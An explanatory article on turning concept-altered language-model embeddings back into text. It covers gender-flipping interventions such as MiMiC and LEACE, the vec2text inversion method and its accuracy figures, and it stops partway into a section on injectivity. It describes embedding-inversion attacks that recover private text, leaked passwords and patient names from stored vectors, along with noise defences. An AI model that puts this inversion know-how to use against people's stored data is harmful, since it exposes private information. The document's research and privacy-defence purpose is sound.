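# Decoding altered language-model representations into counterfactual text

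## What is a concept-flipped representation, and why turn it back into text?

A language model converts the text it receives into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes with those. Researchers can edit the vectors so that they encode something different about the text, such as a woman instead of a man, or praise instead of complaint. The edited vector is a concept-flipped representation. A person can't tell what changed by looking at several hundred numbers, so a few researchers try to turn the edited vector back into a sentence. Most of the direct evidence on how well this works concerns one concept, gender, in short English biographies.

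### From a biography to a vector and back

*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with a lawyer's biography. The biography opens "She received her undergraduate degree from Emory University" and then mentions a law degree (J.D.) from the University of Houston Law Center.

An *encoder* is a network that maps a text $s$ to a vector $h = \mathrm{enc}(s)$. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors are called *hidden states*. An *embedding* is a single vector for the whole text. Avitan and colleagues compute it by averaging the last-layer hidden states of GTR-base, an encoder for text search. Other researchers use the hidden state of one token, often the last, to represent the text up to that point.

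A *concept* is a property of the text that people can name, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the sentiment of a review. A concept is usually spread across many entries of the vector rather than held in a single one. Gender, for example, affects many entries at once, and its effect is visible when many vectors are compared. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 vectors of 2,000 men's biographies and 2,000 women's, and found that vectors of the same gender pointed in visibly more similar directions than vectors of different genders.

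An *intervention* $f$ exploits that separation. It moves the lawyer's vector from the women's region toward the men's and leaves the rest of the vector as nearly alone as the method can manage. The output, $f(\mathrm{enc}(s))$, is the *counterfactual representation*. An *inversion model*, written dec, then produces a text whose embedding lies close to that vector; the usual choice, vec2text, drafts a text and corrects it in rounds. The whole pipeline is

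$$s' = \mathrm{dec}(f(\mathrm{enc}(s)))$$

and $s'$ is the *decoded counterfactual*.

For the lawyer, $s'$ begins "He received his undergraduate degree from Houston College of Law" and places the J.D. at Emory. The pronouns have flipped, as intended, but the two schools have also switched places. A careful human editor would have changed only the pronouns, producing the *reference counterfactual*, $s^*$. The swapped schools are an *off-target change*. The decoder may have decoded a good vector incorrectly (*inversion error*), the altered vector may have differed from the embedding of $s^*$ (*intervention error*), or both. Researchers also decode the unaltered vector for a first indication of which error occurred. This *plain reconstruction*, $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(s))$, shows how much the text changes without an intervention.

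### Why text?

An altered vector can be useful without any decoding. Many interpretability studies put it back into the same network, at the layer it came from, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, did this with BERT, a model that fills in masked words. If a sentence begins "The skater the officers love" and the next word is a masked "is" or "are", the verb should agree with "skater". They edited the hidden state at the masked position so that it wrongly encoded the position as inside the clause about the officers, then checked whether the probability of "are" rose. Edits to the middle layers shifted the verb probabilities in the way English grammar predicts. The experiment needed no decoder because the vector went back into the model that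 produced it, which was also the model being studied.

One reason to turn an altered representation back into text is to find out what the intervention did. An intervention function is computed from statistics over thousands of texts, and its builder cannot tell from the numbers whether it changed only gender or also changed the law school, the job and the tone. Text makes such side effects readable, to the extent that the decoder is faithful.

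The other reason is to use the result with models that don't share the encoder. A GTR vector is useless as input to RoBERTa, because the two models learned their coordinates in separate training runs, but any language model can take a sentence. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) relied on this in *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language*, an earlier version of the same paper. They encoded biographies with GTR, altered the vectors, decoded them into text, and trained RoBERTa-based profession classifiers on the decoded texts together with the originals.

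Text that any model can take also permits a measurement. Let $m(s)$ be a model's prediction for a text $s$, for instance the probability that a classifier assigns to the profession "attorney". The *concept effect* is the average change in that prediction when the concept changes and the rest of the text stays put:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,m(s^*) - m(s)\,\right].$$

Suppose the classifier gives 0.70 for the lawyer's own biography and 0.76 for the version with "he" and "his". The difference, 0.06, is her contribution to the concept effect, which averages such differences over many biographies. For most concepts, someone would have to write each $s^*$ by hand, so the pipeline uses $s'$ instead. The average then also includes the effects of off-target changes. A classifier may respond to the new pronouns, the swapped schools, or both, and the difference in its output doesn't show how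 much each contributed.

### The biographies

For gender, the obvious alternative to decoding an altered representation is to replace "she" with "he" in the text. The dataset behind most of the direct experiments, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), shows how well that works. It contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406), and their median length is 72 tokens. Each biography opens with a sentence that names the occupation, which the researchers removed so that a classifier has to predict the job from the rest. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, which makes the label binary, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither category.

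They then deleted first names and eleven gendered words (the forms of "he" and "she", plus Mr, Mrs and Ms) and trained occupation classifiers on the remaining text. Within each occupation, the classifiers still identified the occupation correctly at different rates for men and women. These gaps still correlated with the occupations' gender balance, at 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 when the gendered words were left in.

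So the biographies of men and women differ in more than their pronouns. Avitan and colleagues see this as a reason to work on vectors, because an encoder picks up subtle cues that nobody could list in advance. But if one gender dominates nursing in the data, the average difference between men's and women's vectors partly reflects nursing, and an intervention built on that difference may change the job along with the gender. Someone who wants to know how a typical biography of a man reads would keep these correlated cues, but someone who wants the concept effect, as defined above, would not.

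Swapping words by rule is still a usable way to make reference counterfactuals. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) makes them this way for the test biographies and scores decoded text against them.

### Interventions that flip

A simple example with two coordinates shows how the interventions differ. The coordinates are uncorrelated, only the first carries the concept, and the second has the same distribution in both groups. The first coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in the source group, and mean −1 and standard deviation 2 in the target group. The vector to be altered comes from the source group and has a first coordinate of 3, one standard deviation above that group's mean.

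AlterRep, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, works from classifiers. It begins with an older procedure, iterative null space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction that the classifier used, trains another on what is left, and so on. The directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ span a concept subspace. The complement of that subspace, the null space, holds everything that does not help a linear classifier predict the concept. AlterRep keeps the null-space part of the vector, $h^N$, and sends the rest to the far side of every separating plane. If the target value lies on the negative side, and the $w_i$ have length 1, this amounts to

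$$f(h) = h^N - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i .$$

The scale $\alpha$ sets how far the vector moves past the planes; Ravfogel and colleagues used $m = 8$ and $\alpha = 4$. In the toy case, with one direction, a separating plane at zero and $\alpha = 1$, the coordinate 3 becomes −3. This reflection reverses the order within the group, so the vectors that encoded the source value most strongly end up encoding the target value most strongly.

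The *mean shift* adds the difference between the two group means to every source vector, $f(h) = h + \mu_{c'} - \mu_c$, where $c$ is the source value of the concept and $c'$ the target value. It needs no classifier to find its direction. The coordinate 3 becomes 3 + (−1 − 2) = 0. Practitioners had used the mean shift for some time because it worked. Singh and colleagues justified it by showing that, of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that carry the source mean onto the target mean, it alters the vectors least in average squared distance. It cannot change the shape of the group, so the shifted vectors still have a spread of 1, while the native vectors in that region have a spread of 2.

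Singh and colleagues therefore proposed a second map, MiMiC (Minimally Modified Counterfactuals), which matches the target group's covariance as well as its mean. It has the form $f(h) = Wh + b$, with

$$W = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{c'}\,\Sigma_c^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_{c'} - W\mu_c ,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_{c'}$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. Many matrices would reproduce the target covariance, some of them by rotating the vectors to no purpose. This one does it with the smallest average squared movement. In the toy case it leaves the second coordinate alone, and on the first it reduces to the ratio of the standard deviations, so $W = 2$ and $b = -1 - 2 \cdot 2 = -5$. The coordinate 3 becomes 1. It stood one standard deviation above the source mean and it lands one standard deviation above the target mean.

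The same formula appears in optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. If both groups are Gaussian, MiMiC is the optimal transport map and carries one group exactly onto the other. Otherwise, it matches only their means and covariances. Saillenfest accordingly lists MiMiC as "Linear OT" and the mean shift as "Mean diff." The formula also needs invertible covariance matrices, which real embeddings do not always have, so Avitan and colleagues add a small regularisation term of $10^{-5}$.

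Matching the covariance makes a measurable difference on real vectors. Singh and colleagues found that, after MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, which is the chance rate in that data. The mean shift mixed the groups less thoroughly. They also trained profession classifiers on BERT vectors and measured the gap between genders in how often the classifiers correctly identified each profession. The root mean square of this gap over professions was 0.155 on the original vectors, 0.141 after the mean shift and 0.093 after MiMiC, while accuracy was 79.9%, 79.7% and 78.5% respectively. These results are good evidence that MiMiC moves a group more completely, but the tests used only vectors and don't show how any single moved vector would read as text.

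Avitan and colleagues push harder still with MiMiC+, which adds a multiple of the mean difference to MiMiC's output:

$$f(h) = f_{\text{MiMiC}}(h) + \alpha\,(\mu_{c'} - \mu_c).$$

They deliberately overshoot the target mean by setting $\alpha = 2$, which moves the toy coordinate from 1 to 1 + 2 · (−3) = −5, two standard deviations past that mean. Their paper defines the difference with the opposite sign, as source mean minus target mean, which would move the coordinate to 7, further into the source group. But their decoded texts overuse markers of the target gender, which fits the sign used here.

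### Erasing is not flipping

An intervention can also remove a concept without replacing it. Belrose and colleagues set out the standard linear method in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. The method is meant to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the concept better than a constant guess would. They proved that this condition holds exactly when the groups have the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier does no better on average than it would if every vector were at its group's mean. When those means are the same, the classifier would receive the same input every time and could only make a constant guess.

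Many maps equalise the means, including the one that sends every vector to zero, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least. It subtracts the overall mean $\mu$, whitens the result (rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated), picks out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original:

$$f(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu).$$

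Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance over both groups together and $P$ is the projection onto the part that covaries with the concept. For a concept with two values, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, $P$ covers at most one direction. Writing $\delta = \mu_{c'} - \mu_c$ for the difference of means, a little algebra then gives

$$f(h) = h - \delta\;\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

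LEACE therefore moves vectors along the same line as the mean shift, but by a distance that depends on the vector. In the toy case with balanced classes, the overall mean of the first coordinate is 0.5, and LEACE sets that coordinate to 0.5 for every vector. This happens because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If they were correlated, LEACE would replace the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, and some variation would remain.

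Three members of the source group, at one standard deviation below the mean, at the mean and one above, fare as follows.

| Intervention on the first coordinate | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep ($\alpha = 1$, plane at zero) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Mean shift | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| MiMiC | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| MiMiC+ ($\alpha = 2$) | −9 | −7 | −5 |
| LEACE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

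The difference between flipping and erasure matters for decoding because a flip has a natural reference counterfactual, such as the lawyer's biography with "he" and "his". Erasure has no equally obvious one, because a third-person English biography nearly always uses a gendered pronoun. Singh and colleagues make a related point that a model with the concept of toxicity erased may lose the ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, and could produce more toxic text. But flipping requires knowing which vectors belong to the source group, because the mean shift and MiMiC move only those vectors, while LEACE applies one map to every vector. In the biography experiments, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network to identify the group, and it predicted gender correctly 96.8% of the time.

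Erasing and flipping are nevertheless closely related, and Saillenfest builds his method on the connection. Mapping each group onto a common distribution with its own invertible function erases the concept. Applying the inverse of the target group's function to the result then restores the concept with its new value. In the toy example, the vector's standard score within the source group is 1, which does not reveal the group. The target-group coordinate with that standard score is also 1, which matches MiMiC's answer. Unlike LEACE's 0.5, the standard score preserves the individual's position within the source group.

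Linear erasure also has limits that follow from its definition. If two groups share a mean but differ in spread, a nonlinear classifier that uses distance from the mean will tell them apart. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, even a linear score can keep some information if we judge it by how well it ranks pairs of examples instead of by average loss.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared flipping and erasure methods directly. They altered the grammatical number of a subject in BERT's hidden states, then applied separate classifiers, trained on other data, to the result. *Completeness* measures how close those classifiers' predictions come to the intended outcome, which is certainty of the new value after a flip and an even split after an erasure. *Selectivity* measures how little their predictions of another property change,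 and *reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two. AlterRep and three nonlinear flipping methods were more complete and more reliable than the two erasure methods at every layer, although no method was reliable at every layer. The study covered neither LEACE nor MiMiC, and a noun's number is simpler than a person's gender across a whole biography, so the results only indirectly support decoding flipped vectors rather than erased ones.

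### Measuring the text

After decoding a vector into text, researchers compare the text with the original biography or with a reference counterfactual. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE measures their overlap in single words, word pairs and the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. BERTScore matches tokens by the similarity of their vectors, so it gives some credit for paraphrase. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the wording of a single text, and low values usually indicate fluent prose. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

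None of these isolates the concept. A biography has only a few gendered words, so a decoder that ignored the intervention and returned the original text would still score well against a reference counterfactual. Studies therefore also report a *flip rate*, the share of outputs, or of the gendered words in them, that show the target value.

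## How does an inversion model recover text from an embedding?

An inversion model starts from a vector and looks for a text whose embedding points in the same direction. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known one, vec2text, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Their concern was privacy. Many companies store embeddings of their documents in outside databases, where the vectors look like noise, and Morris and colleagues wanted to know whether a thief could turn them back into the documents. They state the task as a search. Given a target vector $h$, find

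$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s}\ \cos\big(\mathrm{enc}(s),\, h\big).$$

If $h$ is the embedding of a real text, that text's embedding has a cosine similarity of 1 with $h$, the maximum, and Morris and colleagues assume that no other text's does. The searcher can send any text to the encoder and get its vector back, but never uses the encoder's weights or gradients.

The vector is big enough to hold the text. In a 2024 article for The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, Jack Morris notes that a vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes only about 500 bits. An encoder doesn't have to use that capacity to preserve exact wording, and its layers do destroy some information, but Morris reports that his team never saw two texts share an embedding.

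The number of candidates is what rules out checking them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{150}$ sequences of 32 tokens. Suppose grammar and topic narrowed the choice to ten tokens at each position. That would still leave $10^{32}$ texts, and a machine that embedded a billion of them per second would need about three quadrillion years. Solving for one word at a time doesn't work either, because an embedding like GTR's averages over all the tokens, and each token's hidden state already depends on its neighbours. (A decoder that receives a separate hidden state for every token has an easier job and can sometimes recover the text exactly.)

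### The first guess

Vec2text does most of the searching in advance, through training. Anyone who can query an encoder can make training data for its inverse, since every text they embed yields a pair of text and vector. For GTR-base, Morris and colleagues embedded 5 million Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they used web passages from MS MARCO, a collection for research on search engines. They then trained a network with parameters $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting $\theta$ until the network gives the original texts as high a probability as possible:

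$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log p_\theta\big(s \mid \mathrm{enc}(s)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training texts.

The network is T5-base, a pretrained language model that takes in one sequence and produces another. T5 expects one vector per token as input, but here there is only one vector for the whole text. Morris and colleagues therefore put a small two-layer network in front of it:

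$$\mathrm{EmbToSeq}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. For GTR-base, $h$ has 768 entries and the output has 16 × 768 = 12,288. Cutting the output into 16 pieces gives 16 vectors of the size that T5 accepts. They are *pseudo-tokens*: they sit where word vectors would normally sit, but they correspond to no word. More than 16 brought little benefit in early trials.

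The first guess usually has the right topic and many of the right words, but in the wrong order. On 32-token Wikipedia texts, it scores a BLEU of 31.9 and never matches the original exactly, although its embedding has an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target embedding. Generating many guesses and keeping the one whose embedding is closest to the target raises BLEU only to 34.5.

### Correction by re-embedding

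A guess is itself a text, so the encoder can embed it, and the difference between that embedding and the target carries information about the mistake. Vec2text passes this information to another T5-base network, the *corrector*. If the current guess is $s^{(t)}$, with embedding $\hat{h} = \mathrm{enc}(s^{(t)})$ and word vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the corrector's input is the sequence

$$\big[\mathrm{EmbToSeq}(h),\ \mathrm{EmbToSeq}(\hat{h}),\ \mathrm{EmbToSeq}(h - \hat{h}),\ w_1, \dots, w_n\big].$$

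A separate network projects each of the three vectors into 16 pseudo-tokens, so with a 32-token guess the input has 48 + 32 = 80 positions. The difference $h - \hat{h}$ can be computed from the other two vectors, but including it directly gives the corrector the direction in which the guess's embedding has to move.

To train the corrector, Morris and colleagues ran the first-guess model over the training texts, embedded its guesses, and trained the corrector to output the original text in one step. The corrector's output is often wrong but usually closer to the original than the previous guess, so vec2text embeds the new guess and runs the corrector again. This might not have worked, because the corrector never trained on its own output. Morris and colleagues attribute the success to the variety of the training guesses. Some were already close to the original text and others were far off,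 so a partly corrected text still resembles some of the training guesses.

The worked example below is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first row is the original, and guess 1 is the starting point.

| | Date of birth | Birthplace | Described as | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | |
| Guess 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
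| Guess 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Guess 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Guess 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first correction fixes the year and the occupation and replaces one wrong town with another. The second correction fixes the day and the town, leaving only a comma missing. Rounded to two decimals, guesses 2 and 3 are equally similar to the target, although guess 2 has the wrong birthday and birthplace.

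Re-embedding accounts for most of the improvement. Morris and colleagues trained a second corrector that revised the text without receiving the embedding of the current guess. After 50 rounds, it had recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the full version. The starting text makes little difference. When they replaced the first guess with random tokens, 20 corrections still recovered 50.0% of texts, compared with 51.6% from a proper first guess.

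The last component of vec2text is *sequence-level beam search*, which keeps the best $b$ guesses rather than one. In each round, the corrector proposes $b$ revisions of every guess, the encoder embeds all $b^2$ results, and vec2text keeps the $b$ distinct texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. At $b = 8$, the widest setting Morris and colleagues tried, decoding a single text over 50 rounds requires embedding 3,200 candidates.

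In an example from the *vec2text* code library, which Morris and colleagues maintain, the original sentence describes Jack Morris as a PhD student at Cornell Tech. The model's first guess places him at Cornell University. After 20 corrections of a single guess, the text describes him as a student "in tech at Cornell University". With 20 corrections and a beam of four, the model recovers the original sentence word for word.

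### How much text comes back

These were the BLEU scores in 2023, with the share of exact recoveries for the full method in the last column.

| Texts and encoder | First guess | 1 correction | 50 corrections | 50 corrections and beam search | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, 32 tokens, GTR-base | 31.9 | 50.7 | 85.4 | 97.3 | 92.0% |
| MS MARCO, about 32 tokens, ada-002 | 26.2 | 44.1 | 62.3 | 83.4 | 60.9% |
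| MS MARCO, about 81 tokens, ada-002 | 17.0 | 29.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 8.0% |

People usually quote the 92% figure, which was surprising at the time because the best earlier method scored a BLEU of 1.0 on the same texts. The bottom row is a better guide for biographies, because the median biography in *Bias in Bios* has 72 tokens. At about that length, vec2text gets most of the words right (84% by token F1, a measure of overlap that ignores order) but rarely recovers the whole text.

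All three rows also come from tests on the kind of text that the inverter trained on. Morris and colleagues tested the ada-002 inverter on 15 collections from BEIR, a search benchmark, and BLEU ranged from 95.5 on short Quora questions to 14.5 on news articles of 128 tokens. Much of that drop is due to length, but comparing collections of similar length shows the effect of subject matter. MS MARCO passages averaging 72 tokens scored 59.6, while texts averaging 73 tokens from Climate-FEVER, a fact-checking collection, scored 44.9.

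In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2023 experiments with the published model weights and reproduced the main results. They measured a BLEU of 98.5 with 94.0% exact recovery on 32-token Wikipedia texts, and a BLEU of 54.3 with 8.1% exact recovery on 81-token MS MARCO texts. Results on other collections were mixed. BLEU rose to 54.8 on Climate-FEVER, but fell from 32.7 to 14.7 on the longer Wikipedia passages in Natural Questions and from 22.8 to 8.6 on biomedical abstracts. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the 2023 tests used model versions that were never released, and note that some of those tests covered as few as 90 texts.

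They also found that a trained inverter performs poorly on text of an unfamiliar length. The only public ada-002 inverter was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. On MS MARCO passages that they cut to 32 tokens, one correction raised its BLEU from 20.8 to 40.8, but further corrections didn't help, and even with beam search it reached only 43.4, with 4.8% exact recovery. They have no firm explanation, but shortness can't be the only cause, because the same inverter scored 95.1 on Quora questions averaging 16 tokens. One difference is that the questions are complete, whereas a passage cut at 32 tokens often stops in mid-sentence, which would rarely have happened in training texts that short.

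More recent encoders are not safer from inversion. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested each inverter on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, allowing up to five corrections without beam search. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

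| Category | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These rates aren't comparable to the 92% from 2023 because the search was much shorter, training made two passes over the data instead of 100, and the inverters had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Still, comparing the two encoders shows that the choice of encoder matters a great deal, since the same procedure recovered three times as many health questions from OpenAI's vectors as from GTR's. Avitan and colleagues used GTR as the encoder in their biography experiments.

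### Other ways to search

Training has to start again for every encoder. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 770 GPU-hours for their three. An obvious alternative is to let a general-purpose language model write the candidates and use the encoder only to judge them. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, built such a method. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, proposes possible next tokens for a partial text. A freely available encoder embeds the resulting candidates, and a linear map $W$ converts these vectors into estimates of what the target's own encoder would have produced. The method sends only some of the candidates to that encoder, and after each token it refits $W$ to the answers by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Each candidate $i$ then gets the score

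$$S_i = Z(y_i) + c \cdot Z\big(\cos(\tilde{h}_i, h)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the language model's own score for the token, $\tilde{h}_i$ is the candidate's estimated or actual embedding, $Z$ puts both quantities on a common scale, and $c$ grows as $W$ becomes more accurate.

On 200 MS MARCO texts, the method reached a cosine similarity of 0.75 for GTR-base and 0.70 for text-embedding-3-small. It recovered the gist and some of the words. BLEU-2, a lenient variant of BLEU that counts only single words and word pairs, was 11.0 and 17.1, respectively. Kim and colleagues report that vec2text did far worse, with a BLEU-2 below 3, but they had trained it on only 1,000 texts from another source, whereas Morris and colleagues used 5 million. The comparison helps in choosing a method when training data is scarce. Neither result is nearly good enough for decoding a biography while preserving everything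 except the gender.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a trained inversion model that does not re-embed its guesses, so it does not need the encoder after training. The model starts with 32 blank positions, predicts all of them at once, and fills in the text over several passes. The target vector adjusts the scaling inside every layer. Xiao reports that up to 81.3% of tokens are correct, but the printed examples are much weaker than that figure suggests. For example, a sentence saying that advances in artificial intelligence have transformed modern society came back as one that begins "The revolution of artificial society is a new technology", with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

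### What fills the gaps

An inverter is a language model, so whatever it fails to get from the vector it replaces with something plausible. Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

$$p(s \mid h) \propto p(s)\; p(h \mid s).$$

The factor $p(s)$, the *language prior*, is how likely the text is before the embedding is considered. If no two texts share an embedding, $p(h \mid s)$ is zero for every text but one, so a perfect inverter would not need the prior. A trained network is less precise. It behaves roughly as though several texts with nearby embeddings were all possible, and it favours the one that resembles its training data. This seems to be why "Cornell Tech" became "Cornell University". An example from Elaasar and Lopes looks similar: a question about "early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults" became one about its symptoms and "how is it treated". The prior may also have affected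 their test on paraphrases, in which a language model had substantially reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning. Exact recovery was lower for the paraphrases than for the originals with all three encoders, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Most of a good reconstruction comes from the embedding, and some of it comes from the language model's prior. As a baseline, Xiao ran a language model without any embedding, and it got only 2.1% of tokens right. Seputis and colleagues tested leaked passwords, which a language prior can hardly predict, and the ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones. Readers can't tell from the text which parts came from the prior, because a town that the inverter made up reads as smoothly as one that it recovered.

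Cosine similarity can be high even when a reconstruction gets names or numbers wrong, because these make up a small part of a text and of its embedding. Similarity does track fidelity overall. Across 1,000 reconstructions of GTR embeddings, Morris and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with BLEU, and very few texts had high similarity but low BLEU. But in the 32-token Wikipedia test, average similarity was 0.99 both when vec2text recovered 40% of texts exactly and when it recovered 92%. On all the BEIR collections it was at least 0.95, including the news articles, where BLEU was 14.5. When Morris and colleagues inverted hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names, average similarity was 0.98, but about one full name in nine came out wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson".

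The similarity scale varies between encoders. The barely trained vec2text models in the Zero2Text comparison produced text almost unrelated to the originals, with a similarity of 0.17 under GTR-base but 0.50 under Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated texts are under the same encoder.

### Vectors that no text produced

All of these tests decode embeddings of real texts. In the pipeline for counterfactuals, the inverter receives $f(\mathrm{enc}(s))$ instead, a vector that an intervention has moved, and it never trained on such vectors. The closest thing in the original work is a test of noise as a defence against theft. Morris and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of GTR embeddings,

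$$\mathrm{enc}_{\text{noisy}}(s) = \mathrm{enc}(s) + \lambda\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

then decoded the result with ten corrections and also checked whether the noisy vectors still worked for search. The retrieval score below is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a search engine ranks its top ten results.

| Noise level $\lambda$ | BLEU of the decoded text | Retrieval score |
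| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.4 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 72.3 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The paper's text reports a 10% loss of BLEU, with search intact, at $\lambda = 0.1$. However, the full results show this effect at $\lambda = 0.001$, and at 0.1 both decoding and search have collapsed. Seputis and colleagues saw the same trend on five collections.

In the table's 0.01 row, the noise has a length of about $0.01\sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$ in 768 dimensions. If the original vector has length 1, the noisy one still has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 to it. Search is barely worse, so the vector still carries the topic, but the inversion model no longer recovers the wording. Rounding has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored each coordinate in 8 bits, BLEU on one collection of arguments fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while the retrieval score stayed at 0.281.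 Exact wording evidently depends on fine detail in the vector, which an intervention can disturb even if it doesn't change the topic.

Random noise is a harsher test than a mean shift, though, because it pushes the vector in directions in which real texts seldom differ, whereas a mean shift moves it along a line from one group of real embeddings towards another. A demonstration in the vec2text library is closer to a mean shift. It decodes points on the line between the ada-002 embeddings of the sentence about Jack Morris and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. One or two tenths of the way along, the sentence about Morris comes back unchanged. At three tenths, Cornell Tech becomes "Cornell Institute of Technology". From four to seven tenths, the output mixes the two texts, at one point with a "James Morris" at "New York Tech", and after that it contains only a somewhat garbled version of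 the Dickens passage. This is a single pair of very different texts, but it suggests that decoding an intervention could go wrong in two ways. A small move may leave the text unchanged, and a larger one may change a name or a school that had nothing to do with the concept.

The user also can't rely on cosine similarity to check the text recovered from a moved vector. For the embedding of a real text, a cosine similarity of 1 confirms that the search has succeeded. For a moved vector, there may be no text that reaches 1, so a best similarity of 0.95 could mean that the search stopped too early or that no closer text exists. The plain reconstruction, $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(s))$, doesn't show which explanation is right. It measures inversion error on the kind of vector that the inverter was trained on, and the error on a moved vector is probably larger.

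Other decoders may tolerate altered vectors better. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to take an embedding of a clinical-trial abstract in place of a token and write out the abstract. They say that existing methods "do not invert arbitrary vectors well", though they ran vec2text only on real embeddings, not altered ones. Because the abstracts average 304 tokens, they decoded each section separately, using a version of vec2text trained further on such abstracts. The output reached a similarity of 0.82, but when two medically qualified members of the team had to pick the real abstract from a pair, they chose vec2text's version only once in 50 tries. They chose the Llama model's version 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, even though that model was decoding averages of two embeddings, which no text had produced.

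Ondov and colleagues then tried an intervention much like a gender flip. They found the direction that separates trials on men from trials on women, added it to the embeddings of single-sex trials, and decoded the shifted embeddings. A large enough step completely switched the sex of the participants in the decoded abstracts, while smaller steps gave a mixture of male, female and neutral trials. Measured by cosine similarity, the decoded text stayed fairly close to the shifted embedding, though less so at the largest steps. They did not check whether the drug, disease and results were still those of the original trial.

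## Does an altered representation correspond to any text?

An intervention may produce a vector that no text maps to. This can happen only if the network that turns texts into vectors is not *surjective*, meaning that some vectors don't come from any text. Language models seem to be *injective*, meaning that different texts always give different vectors, but not surjective. Flipping the gender encoded in a biography's vector almost certainly gives a vector that no text produces.

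### Different texts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never end in the same hidden state in decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, which read and write text from left to right. The theorem concerns the hidden state of the last token, the only one that depends on the whole prompt. It holds even though many steps inside a transformer discard information when taken alone. Normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector and loses its original length.

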